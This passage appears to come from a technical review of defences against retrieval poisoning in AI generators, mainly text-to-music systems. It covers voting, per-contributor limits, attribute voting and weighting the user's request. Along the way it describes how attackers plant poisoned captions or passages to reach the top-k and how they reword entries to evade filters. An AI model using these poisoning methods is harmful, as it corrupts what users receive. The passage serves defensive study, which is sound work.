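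$$a\,(k-p)>p,\qquad\text{or}\qquad k>p\left(1+\frac{1}{a}\right)$$

To outvote five poisoned captions, the system must retrieve at least 11 captions if all the genuine ones agree, 16 if half of them do, and 26 if a quarter do. An attacker can roughly double these numbers by planting ten captions instead of five, which takes almost no extra effort.

### More entries, or fewer from each source

Retrieving more entries helps only if the extra ones address the request. In the benchmark, most attacks on the original NQ collection stayed effective however many passages the system retrieved, because the additional passages were largely irrelevant. Adding correct passages to the database worked much better. Five per question reduced the success rate of PoisonedRAG's black-box attack from 62% to 11%, and 30 reduced it to 3%. Each added passage began with the question, which is also how the attack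 gets its poisoned passages into the top-k.

A music service could copy this by writing its own captions for common purposes such as study, sleep or exercise. It could also reserve three of the five places for captions from trusted contributors, so that outsiders could never have a majority. The music would then be less varied. The experiments described here don't test either proposal on captions.

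Another option is to limit how many entries one contributor can have in the top-k. With a limit of one, an attacker would need three accounts to control a majority of five retrieved captions. This requires reliable provenance records, and it offers little protection if anyone can open many accounts. The limit should apply to contributors rather than collections, because an entire database may come from one collection.

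Limiting near-duplicate entries would stop careless attackers without requiring records of where entries came from. But Divide and Doubt shows that a language model can vary the wording of poisoned entries enough to pass a similarity filter.

### When there is no right answer to vote on

Systems that answer questions about images can use separate answering almost unchanged, because their output is text, but they need several retrieved images that show the same detail. In the design that Vis-Poison attacked, only one image reaches the model, so if that image has been edited, no other image can outvote it. For a question about what Rembrandt is holding, retrieving two more pictures of unrelated subjects wouldn't help, because neither would show the answer.

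An image generator retrieves several images but doesn't produce a separate answer from each, so a program has no votes to count. Selecting the largest cluster of retrieved images instead would have selected the attacker's images in BadRDM, where about 3.5 of the four retrieved images were planted.

A majority vote also can't show that one of five music clips is wrong, because clips generated from five captions can all suit the request while sounding quite different. Playing the clips together would not average them into one piece.

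Clustering could make things worse. RAGSentinel assumes that genuine passages agree and poisoned ones differ from them. But when a request is vague, the genuine captions retrieved may describe various recordings, while the attacker's describe a single style. If five of ten retrieved captions are poisoned, a filter that keeps the most consistent half could keep exactly those five. A filter that removes tight clusters, as TrustRAG does, would be more suitable, but it would also remove genuine captions when a request is for a narrow genre.

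TRIS's consistency check has no remembered fact to compare with a caption. A language model could instead judge whether the described sound suits the user's purpose, for example whether detuned drones suit sleep. This is untested but seems feasible, because the attacker in the music study used a language model for a similar judgement, picking styles that oppose the user's purpose.

RobustRAG's biography task is the closest text equivalent, since many different biographies of the same person can be good. RobustRAG's methods might protect the step in which a language model rewrites the user's request. The system would write one prompt from each caption and then combine the prompts, so that a single poisoned caption couldn't determine the result. Without an attack, the keyword version lowered the biography score from 71.8 to 62.2, which Xiang and colleagues attribute to information that keyword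 extraction loses from longer texts. Keeping only widely shared words might similarly keep poisoned text out of a music prompt but make the prompt bland.

### Voting on single attributes

The system can take a vote on the tempo, loudness or main instrument of a piece of music, although the piece as a whole has no right answer. It would extract these attributes from each retrieved caption and use the most common value, or the median for a number. The invented example below has three clean captions and two poisoned ones for a request for sleep music.

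| Attribute | Three clean captions | Two poisoned captions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempo | slow, slow, medium | slow, slow | slow |
| Main instrument | piano, piano, guitar | synthesizer, synthesizer | tie |
| Tuning | not mentioned | detuned, detuned | detuned |

The vote on tempo works but achieves little, because the attacker chose a target that is slow anyway. The attack succeeds on tuning, because caption writers seldom mention that a recording is in tune, so the only votes come from the poisoned captions. Counting each caption that doesn't mention tuning as a vote for ordinary tuning would reverse the result, three to two.

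Applying that rule to every attribute would also discard most of the useful details, since a warm tape sound or a particular instrument may appear in only one genuine caption. An operator could apply it only to attributes that strongly affect mood, such as dissonance, distortion and sudden loudness. Neither approach works when an average of 4.5 of five captions are poisoned, so the operator would have to limit the attacker's share before using attribute voting.

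### Giving the user's words more weight

In a system that combines embeddings numerically, the operator could give the user's request a fixed weight α and divide the rest equally among the retrieved entries. With p poisoned entries among k, their share of the conditioning would be

$$(1-\alpha)\,\frac{p}{k}$$

If 4.5 of the five captions are poisoned, their share is 45% at α = 0.5 and 18% at α = 0.8. Raising α reduces the influence of the genuine captions in the same proportion, so the operator loses some of the benefit of retrieval. A prompt made of joined text has no such setting, so the operator would have to rely on wording or on the generator's own controls.

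A simpler rule would let retrieved captions add details but never contradict the user. This would protect someone who asks for "solo piano, no dissonance", but not someone who asks only for calm study music, because the attacker can supply the details that request leaves out.

For this reason, it may be safer to use retrieval selectively. In the benchmark, a text system that skips retrieval when it doesn't need it was harder to poison. A music service could likewise skip retrieval for detailed requests, or fill gaps from a language model's own knowledge, as some current music systems do. This would reduce all users' exposure to the database, but the vaguest requests would remain most at risk if the service still used retrieval for them.

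### Showing the prompt and checking the result

A service could show users the augmented prompt before generation and mark the words that came from the database, so that users could delete unsuitable ones. But many users wouldn't know what a term such as "hollow reverberation" implies. The check also takes time and attention, so it suits a person composing one track better than an app that plays music all night.

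Showing the prompt would also help attackers, who could enter a likely request and see whether their captions had reached the top-k. The attacker in the music study did not have this feedback. Displaying a shortened version, or only attributes that affect mood, would reveal less.

The operator could also compare the finished music with the request, but this check looks weak because the CLAP similarity between the two changed little in the music study. Repeating the generation and comparing the outputs, as UFID does for images, wouldn't clearly help either, because pieces of calm music should resemble one another even without an attack.

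Similarity to the attacker's target changed much more. An operator doesn't know the target but could list sounds that defeat each common purpose, such as menacing or tense music for sleep, and compare every result with that list. This check is untested, and it would need a threshold set on clean music and listeners to confirm that flagged tracks are unsuitable. Dark ambient music that a user asked for would also score high, so the list would have to depend on the user's stated purpose.
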